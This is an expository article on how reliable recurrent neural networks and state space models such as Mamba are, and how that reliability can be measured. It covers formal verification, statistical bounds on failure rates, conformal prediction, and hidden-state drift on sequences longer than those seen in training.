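# How reliable recurrent neural networks are, and how their reliability can be measured

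## Recurrent networks and the guarantees one might want from them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time, such as the letters of a word, the readings of a sensor, or the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text. After each element it updates a vector called the hidden state, which is its only record of the sequence so far. It uses the same update function at every step, so a network with a fixed number of parameters can process a sequence of any length. The classic designs date from 1990 to 2014, and for some years they were the usual tool for translation and speech recognition. Transformers, which use attention to relate all the tokens of a text to one another, then became the usual choice for language modelling. Recurrence returned to language modelling with Mamba, a model that appeared in 2023.

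Developers usually report one number for a recurrent network, its accuracy on examples held out of training. People who depend on the network may also want to know how often it will err in daily use, whether a small change to an input can flip its answer, and whether any input exists on which it errs. These questions require different evidence, and a network can do very well by one standard and badly by another.

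### How a recurrent network computes

Write $x_t$ for the element that arrives at step $t$ and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that step. The network starts from a fixed state $h_0$ and applies

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

until the sequence ends. A second function, $f$, reads the output from the state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)*, distinguish two cases. Where $f$ returns accept or reject, the network sorts strings into two classes. Where $f$ returns a probability for each possible next token, the network is a language model. Training sets the parameters inside $g$ and $f$ from examples, and nobody writes down what the individual numbers in the state should stand for.

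The smallest case has a hidden state of one number, inputs that are 0 or 1, and the update $h_t = \tanh(x_t + 0.5\,h_{t-1})$ with $h_0 = 0$. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The network accepts a sequence if the final state exceeds 0.5. On the sequence 1, 0 the first step gives $h_1 = \tanh(1) \approx 0.76$ and the second gives $h_2 = \tanh(0.38) \approx 0.36$, so the network rejects. On the sequence 0, 1 the states are 0 and 0.76, so it accepts. Both sequences contain one 0 and one 1, but in the first the effect of the 1 has shrunk by about half by the final step. This network accepts exactly the strings that end in 1, whatever their length, and a short argument about intervals can prove it.

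The toy network is an Elman network, the original form, which Jeffrey Elman described in 1990. In a full-size network, the state is a vector and the update is $h_t = \tanh(W^x x_t + W^h h_{t-1} + b)$, where training determines the matrices $W^x$ and $W^h$ and the vector $b$. Every coordinate of the new state can depend on every coordinate of the old one. The network rewrites its whole state at every step, so information that matters fifty steps later has to persist through fifty rounds of multiplication by $W^h$ and tanh. Elman networks are hard to train on tasks with such long gaps.

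The LSTM (long short-term memory, 1997) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit, 2014) both use gates as the remedy. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that scales another vector coordinate by coordinate. The network computes it at each step from the current input and the previous state. In its usual form, the LSTM has a memory vector $c_t$ and an output vector $h_t$. A forget gate scales the old memory, an input gate scales the new material, and their sum becomes the new memory. An output gate then determines how much of that memory appears in $h_t$. When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, the memory passes through a step almost unchanged. The GRU has no separate memory. Its update gate $z_t$ mixes the old state with a candidate $\tilde h_t$ to give $h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$, where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.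 A reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. Because the GRU averages the two, its state stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there. The LSTM's memory is harder to bound in a proof because it is a sum with no upper limit. Weiss and colleagues concatenate $c_t$ and $h_t$ and treat the result as the LSTM's hidden state.

State space models drop the tanh around the old state. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, write the layer as

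$$h_t = \mathrm{gate}(x_t)\cdot h_{t-1} + \mathrm{inc}(x_t)$$

so that the new state is a linear function of the previous one: multiply by a matrix, then add a vector. In the older models of this family the matrix is the same at every step. In Mamba it depends on the current token. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, give the matrix as $\exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is diagonal and $\Delta_t$ is a positive quantity that the layer computes from the token. The entries of $A$ are negative, so the factors lie between 0 and 1. A large $\Delta_t$ shrinks the old state towards zero, and a small one leaves it nearly intact, much as the forget gate does in an LSTM. Linearity has a practical benefit: two linear updates in a row amount to one linear update, so hardware can work through a long training text in parallel instead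 of step by step. The model as a whole is still far from linear, because the factors depend on the input and each layer passes its state through a further non-linear function.

### Recurrence in the language models of 2026

Recurrent layers are appealing because they save memory. An attention layer stores an entry for every token it has processed, so its memory grows with the text, while a recurrent layer's state stays the same size. IBM's *Hybrid thinking*, an article on the company's Granite 4.0 models, cites memory savings of as much as 70%, though the figure comes from IBM's own product director. A state of fixed size cannot hold everything, so most current designs keep a minority of attention layers, which can look up an earlier token directly.

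Such hybrids are now ordinary products. Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*, list three, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, and the company has since released *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), with 120 and 30 billion. In the Jamba family, according to Le Mercier and colleagues, seven of every eight blocks are Mamba blocks. *M²RNN* (2026) calls one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers common practice in production, and *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled comparison at eight billion parameters in which a hybrid with a small share of attention beat both purely recurrent and pure-attention models. The best ratio is not settled. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models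 use three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and that a ratio of seven to one reduced recall.

The recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 use Gated DeltaNet. Its update is linear in the previous state, so it belongs with the state space models here, but it writes into the state only the difference between what the state already predicts and what the new token brings. According to *What Broke & Why*, removing these layers multiplied the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrids with Gated DeltaNet and with Mamba-2, attention performs the lookup while the recurrent layers help to construct the query. If so, a corrupted hidden state could cause a working attention layer to retrieve the wrong information, and adding attention would not by itself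 make the recurrence harmless. It is also hard to remove a single token from the recurrent state afterwards. *TokenGate* (2026), a method that discards unneeded tokens to save memory, can delete their entries from attention layers one by one, but the recurrent state has merged them all into a single matrix.

Research on the recurrence itself continues in two directions. *Mamba-3* (2026) keeps the linear update and makes it more expressive by letting the state transitions take complex values. *M²RNN* goes back to a non-linear update, with a matrix as the state.

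### What "correct" means

Judging whether an output is wrong requires a specification, which is a precise statement of which outputs are correct for which inputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write a specification as a precondition and a postcondition. For every input that satisfies the precondition, the network's output must satisfy the postcondition.

Simple email addresses make a good example, because a specification for them fits on one line. Weiss and colleagues use the pattern

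`[a-z][a-z0-9]*@[a-z0-9]+.(com|net|co.[a-z][a-z])`

over an alphabet of 38 characters: 26 lower-case letters, ten digits, the @ and the full stop. An address is a letter, then any number of letters or digits, an @, at least one letter or digit, a full stop, and one of the permitted endings. The precondition admits every string over the alphabet. The postcondition is that the network accepts the string if it fits the pattern and rejects it otherwise.

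Most tasks, such as producing a good translation or a fair summary, have no such line, so the people who build a system for them can specify only parts of its behaviour. Alsmann and Lange give the example of requiring a model to reject every input that contains a symbol from a given list of suspicious ones. They also describe what would violate this property, which is an input that contains such a symbol and that the model accepts. Proving the property therefore means showing that no such input exists.

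### Four claims about one network

Let $N(x)$ be the network's answer on the string $x$ and $S(x)$ the answer the specification requires. The weakest claim in common use is high average accuracy, which means that $N(x) = S(x)$ for a large share of the strings on a given test list. That share depends heavily on which strings are on the list. Of all strings of length 10 over the 38 characters, about 395 million are addresses, or one in 16 million. A network that rejects everything would therefore score above 99.9999% on strings of that length drawn at random, but 50% on a list that is half addresses.

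A bound on the failure rate replaces the list with the conditions of use. The operational distribution, $D$, records how often each kind of input occurs where the network does its work, and the claim is that the probability of a wrong output on an input from $D$ stays below some figure:

$$P_{x\sim D}\,[\,N(x) \neq S(x)\,] \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose the network checks a sign-up form and misclassifies every string that lacks an @, but no others. If one visitor in 5,000 leaves out the @, the failure rate is 0.0002. If someone discovers the fault and submits only strings without one, the failure rate is 1, even though the network's parameters haven't changed. The bound therefore applies to the network under a particular input distribution, and is no longer guaranteed if that distribution shifts.

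Neither claim rules out any particular error. The next claim, that the network is correct on every input close to some known input, rules out all errors within a small region. For numerical inputs, Kwiatkowska and Zhang define this as local robustness. Given an input $x$ with the correct label $y$ and a distance $\epsilon$, the network must return $y$ for every $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. This definition suits sensor readings, because a small enough disturbance should not change the right answer. It suits strings less well, because changing a single character can change the right answer. The address ab@cd.com has nine characters, and replacing one of them with any of the other 37 gives 333 neighbours. Only 130 of these are still addresses; replacing the @ with a letter, for example, makes the string invalid. A network that gave the same answer over the whole neighbourhood would therefore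 be robust but wrong on 203 strings. One can instead require the network to be correct on every neighbour, or allow only changes that should not matter, such as swapping one letter for another in the name before the @. A computer can quickly check 333 strings, but with audio or sensor data the neighbourhood contains infinitely many points (at least in exact arithmetic), so they cannot be checked one by one.

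The strongest claim is that $N(x) = S(x)$ for every string $x$. One counterexample refutes it. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on this task to 100% accuracy on both the training and test sets, but it wrongly accepted 25.net, which has no @. That error doesn't change the test score or show that the network fails near ab@cd.com, and it raises the failure rate in use only by the frequency of 25.net among the inputs.

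Correctness on all strings implies all the weaker guarantees, which are less clearly ordered by strength. A proof about the neighbours of ab@cd.com rules out every error among them, which a failure rate cannot do. But the proof does not cover any other string, so it puts no useful bound on how often the network fails in use.

### Why sequences are hard to cover

The direct way to establish the strongest claim would be to try every string. There are $38^{10}$ strings of length 10 over the 38 characters, or about $6.3 \times 10^{15}$, so checking them at a million strings a second would take about two hundred years. Each additional character multiplies the work by 38, and at length 20 there are roughly $4 \times 10^{31}$ strings.

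Sequences can be of any length, whereas the inputs to an image classifier, though also vast in number, are usually all one size. The email pattern allows a name of any length before the @, and the recurrence works the same way at step ten thousand as at step ten. Even checking every string of up to 10 characters would not show whether an eleventh could move the hidden state to a value it had not reached before. Language models do have a maximum length in practice, but this makes a complete check only slightly more feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already about $6 \times 10^{18}$ texts of four tokens, and NVIDIA extended Nemotron 3.5 Super to a context of a million.

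### Proof without enumeration

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a specification. It can report that the specified property holds, that it fails (ideally with a counterexample), or that the result is unknown. A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. A complete verifier, given enough time, never returns "unknown" for a problem it accepts.

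There are too many strings to check one by one, so verifiers calculate with sets of states. An over-approximation is a set that contains every state the network can reach, and possibly others. If the specification holds throughout the set, it holds for the network. The one-number network from earlier, which should accept exactly the strings that end in 1, is small enough to verify by hand. Its state before the last character lies between −1 and 1, because tanh never leaves that range. If the last character is 0, the final state lies between $\tanh(-0.5)$ and $\tanh(0.5)$, or about −0.46 and 0.46. Both are below the threshold of 0.5, so the network rejects every string that ends in 0, however long the string is.

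The other half of the proof fails with this set. If the last character is 1, the final state lies between $\tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46$ and $\tanh(1.5) \approx 0.91$, and the threshold falls inside that range. A sound verifier must return "unknown" here, although the network makes no mistake. The range is too wide because the set includes states near −1, which the network never reaches. The state starts at 0 and no input is negative, so the state never becomes negative, and the set can be narrowed from −1 to 1 down to 0 to 1. The final state after a 1 is then at least $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, and the network accepts. The only remaining case is the empty string, which leaves the state at 0, and the network correctly rejects it.

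The state of a real network has hundreds of coordinates, and tightening the set takes a lot of computation. Kwiatkowska and Zhang observe that methods which relax the problem in this way, and tolerate some "unknown" answers, scale better than complete ones. Alsmann and Lange proved that complete methods are impossible for state space models with unlimited precision and input length, because no algorithm can decide for every such model whether it accepts any input at all.

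## What a good test score does and does not establish

Most recurrent networks in use cannot be proved reliable, so the evidence for their reliability comes mainly from tests on examples that the developers kept out of training. One very large test comes from speech synthesis, where a system must turn digits into words before pronouncing them. Gorman and Sproat (2016), in *Minimally Supervised Number Normalization*, trained an LSTM at Google to do this for Russian, where number words change with case and gender. Each input was a number between one and a million, with a mark for its grammatical form. The network had four LSTM layers, two processing the characters forwards and two backwards, and it output a sequence of number words.

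Google already had a hand-built grammar that did this task, and Gorman and Sproat could collect 22 million training examples because the grammar supplied the correct answers. They held out 2.2 million examples as a development set, on which developers check a network while they can still change it. After a day of training, the label error rate on this set (the share of output words that are wrong) was 0%. On another 240,000 held-out tokens it was below 0.0001, but a few errors remained. For 9801, the network produced the words for 9701, with all the endings correct. The number and details of the errors varied from one training run to the next.

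A listener can forgive a wrong case ending but will be misled by a wrong number, because nothing in the speech shows that it is wrong. Gorman and Sproat therefore concluded that they could not use the network. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues, in *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, call errors catastrophic when they affect the accuracy of what the listener hears as well as the naturalness of the voice. A label error rate gives these errors the same weight as errors that affect only naturalness, so anyone who wants to bound the failure rate has to decide first which outputs count as failures.

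### What a run without failures implies

Suppose a network's failure rate is $p$, and testers draw $n$ inputs independently from the operational distribution. The network passes one test with probability $1-p$ and all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely. To find out how unlikely, choose a small probability $\delta$ and solve

$$(1-p)^n = \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

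If a network passes all $n$ tests, the testers can state with confidence $1-\delta$ that its failure rate is at most $1-\delta^{1/n}$, because a network with a higher failure rate would have less than a $\delta$ chance of passing them all. For large $n$, this bound is close to $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the bound is about $3/n$.

If a network passes 2,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.15%, or one failure in about 670 inputs. To support a rate below one in a million, testers need about 3 million tests without a failure. A network with a perfect score on a few thousand examples can still make many errors, including simple ones like accepting an email address without an @, which Weiss and colleagues found.

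The 95% describes the test and is not the probability that the network's failure rate is below the bound. If 1,000 networks each fail on 0.2% of inputs, about 18 of them will pass 2,000 random tests by luck, since $0.998^{2000}$ is about 0.018. Their clean records will seem to support a failure rate below 0.15%, which is false for all 18. The bound is sound for a network that the developers finalized before the test, but not for the best of many attempts or for a network that they adjusted until the errors on that same test set disappeared.

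This may explain part of Gorman and Sproat's result. If we treat each development example as a random test, 2.2 million without an error imply a failure rate below 1.4 in a million. At that rate, two or more errors in 240,000 tokens would occur less than 5% of the time. But development sets are used to guide changes, and Gorman and Sproat had already added 240,000 short numbers to the training data because the network handled them poorly in preliminary experiments. The test tokens may also have contained a different mix of numbers, and the 0% may be rounded. The paper does not establish which of these explains the result.

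### When some tests fail

The formula for a clean run does not apply once a test has failed. A more general tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the observed share of failures, $\hat p$, can stray from the true rate:

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2).$$

To keep the right-hand side down to $\delta$, set $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)=\delta$, take logarithms and solve for the number of tests:

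$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

This holds for any number of failures and covers errors in both directions, so it suits estimating an unknown rate. It requires more tests than necessary to show that a rate is very low, because the same margin has to hold for a network that fails half the time, where chance fluctuations are largest, and halving the margin takes four times as many tests. The table compares the two at 95% confidence.

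| Random tests | Upper bound on the failure rate if no test fails | Hoeffding margin on either side of the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 13.6 percentage points |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 3.0 percentage points |
| 240,000 | 0.0012% | 0.28 percentage points |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.08 percentage points |

With a few failures, the exact binomial calculation lies between these extremes. For one failure in $n$ tests, the upper bound $p$ satisfies $(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = \delta$. One failure in 2,000 raises the bound from 0.15% to 0.24%. In a second experiment, Gorman and Sproat tested two networks on 1,000 random numbers in their dictionary form. After training on 28,000 examples, the LSTM scored 99.9% and a network with attention scored 100%. The upper bounds on their failure rates are 0.47% and 0.30%, so one error is weak evidence that one network is better. Also, 56% of the test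 numbers appeared in that training set. On the 440 that did not, a perfect score supports an upper bound of only about 0.7%.

Statistical model checking uses this kind of sampling to check a system against a formal specification. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used it to check whether a network accepts only strings that a specification allows. Their program draws random strings one at a time, runs the network on each and checks whether the specification allows it. The program stops at the first string that the network wrongly accepts, and reports success if it finds none in the planned number of strings.

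Khmelnitsky and colleagues take the planned number of test strings from Hoeffding's inequality, with $\varepsilon$ for the tolerated error rate and $\gamma$ for the tolerated risk of a false report of success. They print it as $\ln(2/\varepsilon)/(2\gamma^2)$, but the two parameters are swapped, and it should be $\ln(2/\gamma)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. The swap made no difference in their experiments, where both parameters were 0.0005, but it matters when they differ. For an error rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the printed formula gives about 1,500 strings, which is about half of what even a run with no errors needs to support that claim. The program reports success only after a run with no errors, so the formula for an error-free run is enough. At Khmelnitsky and colleagues' setting, that formula requires about 15,200 strings, against 16.6 million from Hoeffding's inequality.

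Those strings may not be relevant to any real use. Before each letter, the program either stops, with a fixed probability, or adds a random letter. If the stopping probability is 0.1, the average length is nine letters, and a string of 100 letters or more turns up about once in 38,000 draws. Random strings can also miss everything of interest. In the email task, for example, hardly any of them would be valid addresses.

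Random strings can also expose errors that an ordinary test set misses. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks to recognise contact sequences, chains of people who met one after another in the right order, using records of who met whom in schools, hospitals and other places. The networks averaged about 99% accuracy on test sets containing genuine chains and chains with random breaks in them. Random sampling then found a wrongly accepted sequence for every network, in half a second on average. The two results are consistent because the tests draw sequences from different distributions. Either test indicates how often a network will fail in use only if its sequences resemble those the network will be given.

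### Drawing tests as real inputs arrive

The bounds above hold only for the distribution from which the testers draw. Suppose 95% of the inputs in use are short and the network fails on 0.01% of them, while 5% are long and it fails on 10% of those. (Recurrent networks often do fail on inputs longer than those in training.) The true failure rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.0051,$$

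or 0.51%, about 51 times the rate on short inputs. A team that runs 2,000 tests on short inputs alone has an 82% chance of seeing no failure. It would then claim a rate below 0.15%, and more short tests would only make it surer of the wrong figure.

Software engineers call the operational distribution the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability is always a property of a system and a particular group of users together. For example, GPT-4o, a transformer, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Someone with nine questions like those in the first test for every one like those in the second would get 87% correct answers, and someone with the opposite mix would get 59%. The test scores come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language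 Models* (2025), which also argues that accuracy alone does not show how uncertain one should be about failures in future use.

Testing to find errors is different from testing to measure reliability. A developer who wants to repair a network should look for hard and suspicious inputs, but the share of these that fail is not an estimate of the network's failure rate. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

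One test can both reveal many failures and estimate the failure rate if the team corrects for how it chose the inputs. In the example above, it could test 1,000 short and 1,000 long inputs. It would expect about 100 failures among the long ones and probably none among the short. Weighting the failure rate for long inputs by 0.05 and the rate for short inputs by 0.95 gives an overall estimate of 0.5%. To choose these weights, the team has to know that 5% of real inputs are long.

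The tests must also be independent and correctly judged. If 2,000 tests come from 200 recordings, ten from each, and all the tests from one recording tend to pass or fail together, they provide little more evidence than 200 independent tests. The bound on the failure rate is then about 1.5% instead of 0.15%. If the judge misses half of all failures, a clean run of 2,000 independent tests supports a failure rate below 0.30%, and running more tests does not remove that factor of two. The errors of Gorman and Sproat's networks changed from one training run to the next, so a clean record for one network cannot simply be assumed to hold after retraining.

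In Zhao's example of a usable claim, an operator accepts a customer-support model for billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on severe failures is below 2.5% per conversation. Under the formula for a clean run, 119 independent and representative conversations without a severe failure would be enough. Ordinary testing can therefore check a target this modest.

### Building the failure rate from small regions

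Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, tried to get more from a limited number of labelled examples. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate two numbers for each one: the probability $Op_i$ that an input in use falls into cell $i$, and the probability $\lambda_i$ that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The failure rate is the weighted sum

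$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i .$$

Their main example is a classifier of points in a square. They divide the square into 250 by 250 cells with sides of 0.004 and assume that each cell has one correct label, because points with different labels in the data are at least about 0.004 apart. They estimate $Op_i$ by smoothing the density of the collected points, and $\lambda_i$ by running the network on random points in the cell. If a cell contains points with different labels, they assume the worst and set $\lambda_i$ to 1.

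| Data | Test error | All cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the main example, the errors cluster in the part of the square where inputs are most frequent, so weighting the errors by how often each kind of input occurs raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%. For the two image sets, the estimate is higher than the test error because it includes slightly disturbed versions of each image, and these networks are sensitive to such changes.

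The low figures for the point data deserve some suspicion. Many cells contain no labelled point, and for these Zhao and colleagues take the correct label to be whatever the network predicts for most random points in the cell. If the network is consistently wrong across such a cell, the method records no failures. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where the network does badly over a whole region. Their confidence limits do not account for this risk, and the figures reported for the main example appear inconsistent. They give a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.4899%, but with that variance their own formula gives about 0.88%. The printed limit matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

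Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, warn that developers usually collect similar numbers of examples for every class, whatever the frequencies in use. The density of such a dataset doesn't show how often inputs occur in use, so it can't supply the weights. Inputs logged during use are a better source, and they need no labels for this purpose. Because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values, Dong and colleagues estimate the density for images in a compressed representation and evaluate only a random sample of regions.

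Cells are even harder to define for sequences. A sequence of a hundred sensor readings has $10^{100}$ cells if each reading's range is divided into ten parts. In text, as with the email addresses, inputs may have different labels even within a small neighbourhood. A coarser division is more practical. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems built from several language models, groups inputs by features that predict difficulty and counts how many inputs in a usage log fall into each group. For a recurrent network, input length is an obvious feature to try.

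A short log leaves each input group's weight uncertain, which makes the overall failure rate uncertain too. If 5 of 100 logged inputs are long, the 95% binomial interval for the true share of long inputs runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. With the failure rates from the earlier example, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.17% to 1.14%, even if the team knew the rate within each group exactly.

### Small errors over many steps

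Up to here a failure has been one wrong answer to one input. Many recurrent networks produce an output at every step, and their developers often report accuracy per step. If the chance of an error is 0.1% at each step and errors are independent, a sequence of 1,000 steps is free of errors with probability

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If errors at different steps are independent, a network that is 99.9% accurate per step would make at least one error in almost two-thirds of 1,000-step sequences. To keep 99% of those sequences free of errors, its error rate per step has to be about one in 100,000.

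Independence is doubtful in a recurrent network because each state depends on the one before it. In the one-number network of the previous section, a disturbance of the state shrinks by at least half at each step and soon becomes negligible. But in an LSTM whose forget gate is near 1, a mistake in the memory lasts as long as anything else stored there.

When a network's errors persist, its rate of wrong outputs can be much higher than its rate of memory slips. For example, a network might have to report, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far is even. One slip in its memory makes every later answer wrong until a second slip undoes the first. If the chance of a slip is 0.1% at each step, 37% of 1,000-digit sequences contain no slip, but about 28% of all outputs are wrong and the final answer is right only 57% of the time.

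Errors can also depend on features of the input rather than chance. One of Khmelnitsky and colleagues' networks wrongly accepted the string a, b, c, e, e. It also wrongly accepted every string they made by repeating the first four letters, up to 100 times. They could build a similar family of strings from 81 of the 109 errors that another of their methods found, and in each family more than 20 of the strings they tried were also errors. Errors like these recur whenever the pattern does, so the number of failures a user sees depends on how often their inputs contain it.

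With an average error rate of 0.1% per step, the failure rate for whole sequences of 1,000 steps can therefore be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if the errors all fall in a few sequences that are wrong at every step, and 100% if every sequence contains one error. To measure it, testers have to run whole sequences of realistic length and count each as one test. If 2,000 such sequences run without an error, that supports a failure rate below 0.15% per sequence. Treating their 2 million steps as independent tests would give a bound a thousand times smaller, which the evidence does not support.

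### Prediction sets and their average guarantee

A system can return a set of answers instead of a single one, and state how often such sets contain the right answer. Conformal prediction does this with any trained network. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) analyses its simplest version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a network forecasts a number, and the developers have 99 further examples with known outcomes. They compute the size of the forecast error on each example and take the 90th smallest, $q$. For a new input, the prediction set is every value within $q$ of the forecast.

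If the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the hundred is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to take any of the hundred places in the ranking. It has a 90% probability of falling within the first 90, so the set contains the true value at least 90% of the time. This holds regardless of how the network works or how good it is, although a poor network produces wide sets.

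The 90% is an average over inputs and over possible calibration samples. In the example with short and long inputs, the sets could contain the true value for 94.7% of short inputs and for none of the long ones, and the average would still be 90%. The method also does not reduce the amount of data needed to guarantee that failures are rare. For sets that miss the true value at most once in a million cases, developers need at least 999,999 calibration examples. With fewer, the method can keep its guarantee only by returning a set that contains every possible value.

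Successive points in a time series are rarely exchangeable, since today's temperature resembles yesterday's. Barber and Pananjady show that the loss is often small. Let $1-\alpha$ be the intended coverage, $n$ the number of calibration points, and $L$ the number of past points that the forecaster uses. Let $\beta(\tau)$ measure how far two parts of the series separated by a gap of $\tau$ steps are from being independent, with 0 for full independence. For a forecaster trained on separate data, and a series whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, coverage is at least

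$$1-\alpha-\min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau+L}{n-L+1}+2\beta(\tau)\right\}.$$

With a 90% coverage target, 1,000 calibration points, a memory of 20 steps, and a series in which dependence practically vanishes after 30 steps, the first term is 50/981, so coverage can drop by about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 calibration points, it can drop by only half a point. Barber and Pananjady also prove that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, because for some series the loss is nearly that large.

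Recurrent networks do not quite fit this result, because a network that carries its hidden state from the start of the series uses every earlier point. $L$ then grows with the series, and the bound becomes useless. If the developers restart the network from $h_0$ on a window of the last 20 points for each forecast, $L$ is 20 and the bound applies, but the forecasts may be less accurate. A network in which the influence of older points fades quickly might come close to the same guarantee without the restart, but showing this would require a further argument about its state.

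*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) likewise finds that weak dependence causes only a small loss of coverage, and that a change in the distribution is the main problem. Suppose forecast errors are normally distributed around zero, so a 90% set extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the forecast. If a faulty sensor then shifts all the errors by three standard deviations, sets of the same width contain the true value only about 9% of the time.

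*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) proves that, without assumptions about how the distribution may change, no procedure can guarantee the coverage of an unlimited series of prediction sets. The system has to issue each set before the outcome is known, and a sudden shift can move the outcome far outside it.

Prediction sets can still be adjusted after the data change. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, widens the next set after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. This controls the share of misses over a long period, but the share can be much higher in individual stretches. The method also requires the true value soon after each forecast. In weather forecasting that value becomes available without extra work, but a person would have to listen to the output of a system that reads numbers aloud. *Non-exchangeable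 Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) avoids this requirement by reweighting the old calibration examples using a few unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. Those inputs become available only once the shift has begun, so the method cannot protect the first forecasts after a sudden change.

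## How the hidden state goes wrong on unfamiliar sequences

A recurrent network accepts sequences of any length, but its performance can collapse on sequences longer than those it was trained on. One version of Mamba-2, with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, report that its perplexity on a collection of books is 9.5 at that length and 1,479 at 64,000 tokens. A perplexity of 1,479 is roughly equivalent to choosing the next token from 1,479 equally likely options. The words in a book don't become much more unusual as it goes on, so the hidden state is the likely cause.

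The hidden state can drift into regions it never reached in training. It can also be the wrong kind of memory for the task, in which case more training won't help. Some short passages overwrite it, even in a text of ordinary length.

### States that training never visited

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, measured perplexity at each position in a text. They count a model as generalising to a longer length if its perplexity never rises above the best value it reached within the training length. The published Mamba and Mamba-2 models fail this test. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the state is almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048, the training length. A few groups of state coordinates account for most of the change.

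A single coordinate is enough to show how this can happen. Let $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + u_t$, starting from 0, where $\lambda$ is a fixed factor between 0 and 1 and the inputs $u_t$ are independent with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. After $t$ steps, the variance of the state is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\lambda^{2t}}{1-\lambda^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$, the variance settles within a few hundred steps, so training on 2,048 tokens covers the full range of states. With $\lambda = 0.9999$, the variance reaches 34% of its final value at step 2,048 and 81% at step 8,192, so the standard deviation grows by about 55% between those steps. With $\lambda = 1$, the variance never settles, and the standard deviation doubles whenever the length quadruples. A coordinate that forgets slowly will therefore leave the range seen in training on long texts, even if the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

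Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's unexplored states hypothesis is that the rest of the network learns to process only the hidden states that occur in training. Every training text starts from a state of zeros and ends after 2,048 tokens, so states that take longer to build up never appear. With enough training, the network becomes specialised in the early states and fails on the later ones.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's other experiments fit this account. Models trained on shorter texts failed sooner, and larger models needed longer training texts to avoid the problem. More training also made the problem worse. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, began to fail on longer texts only after it had seen about 7.5 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for its size. They also compared a model's predictions after a full text with its predictions after the same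 text without its opening. The opening of an 8,192-token text should hardly affect the next word at the end, but removing it considerably changed the predictions of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2.

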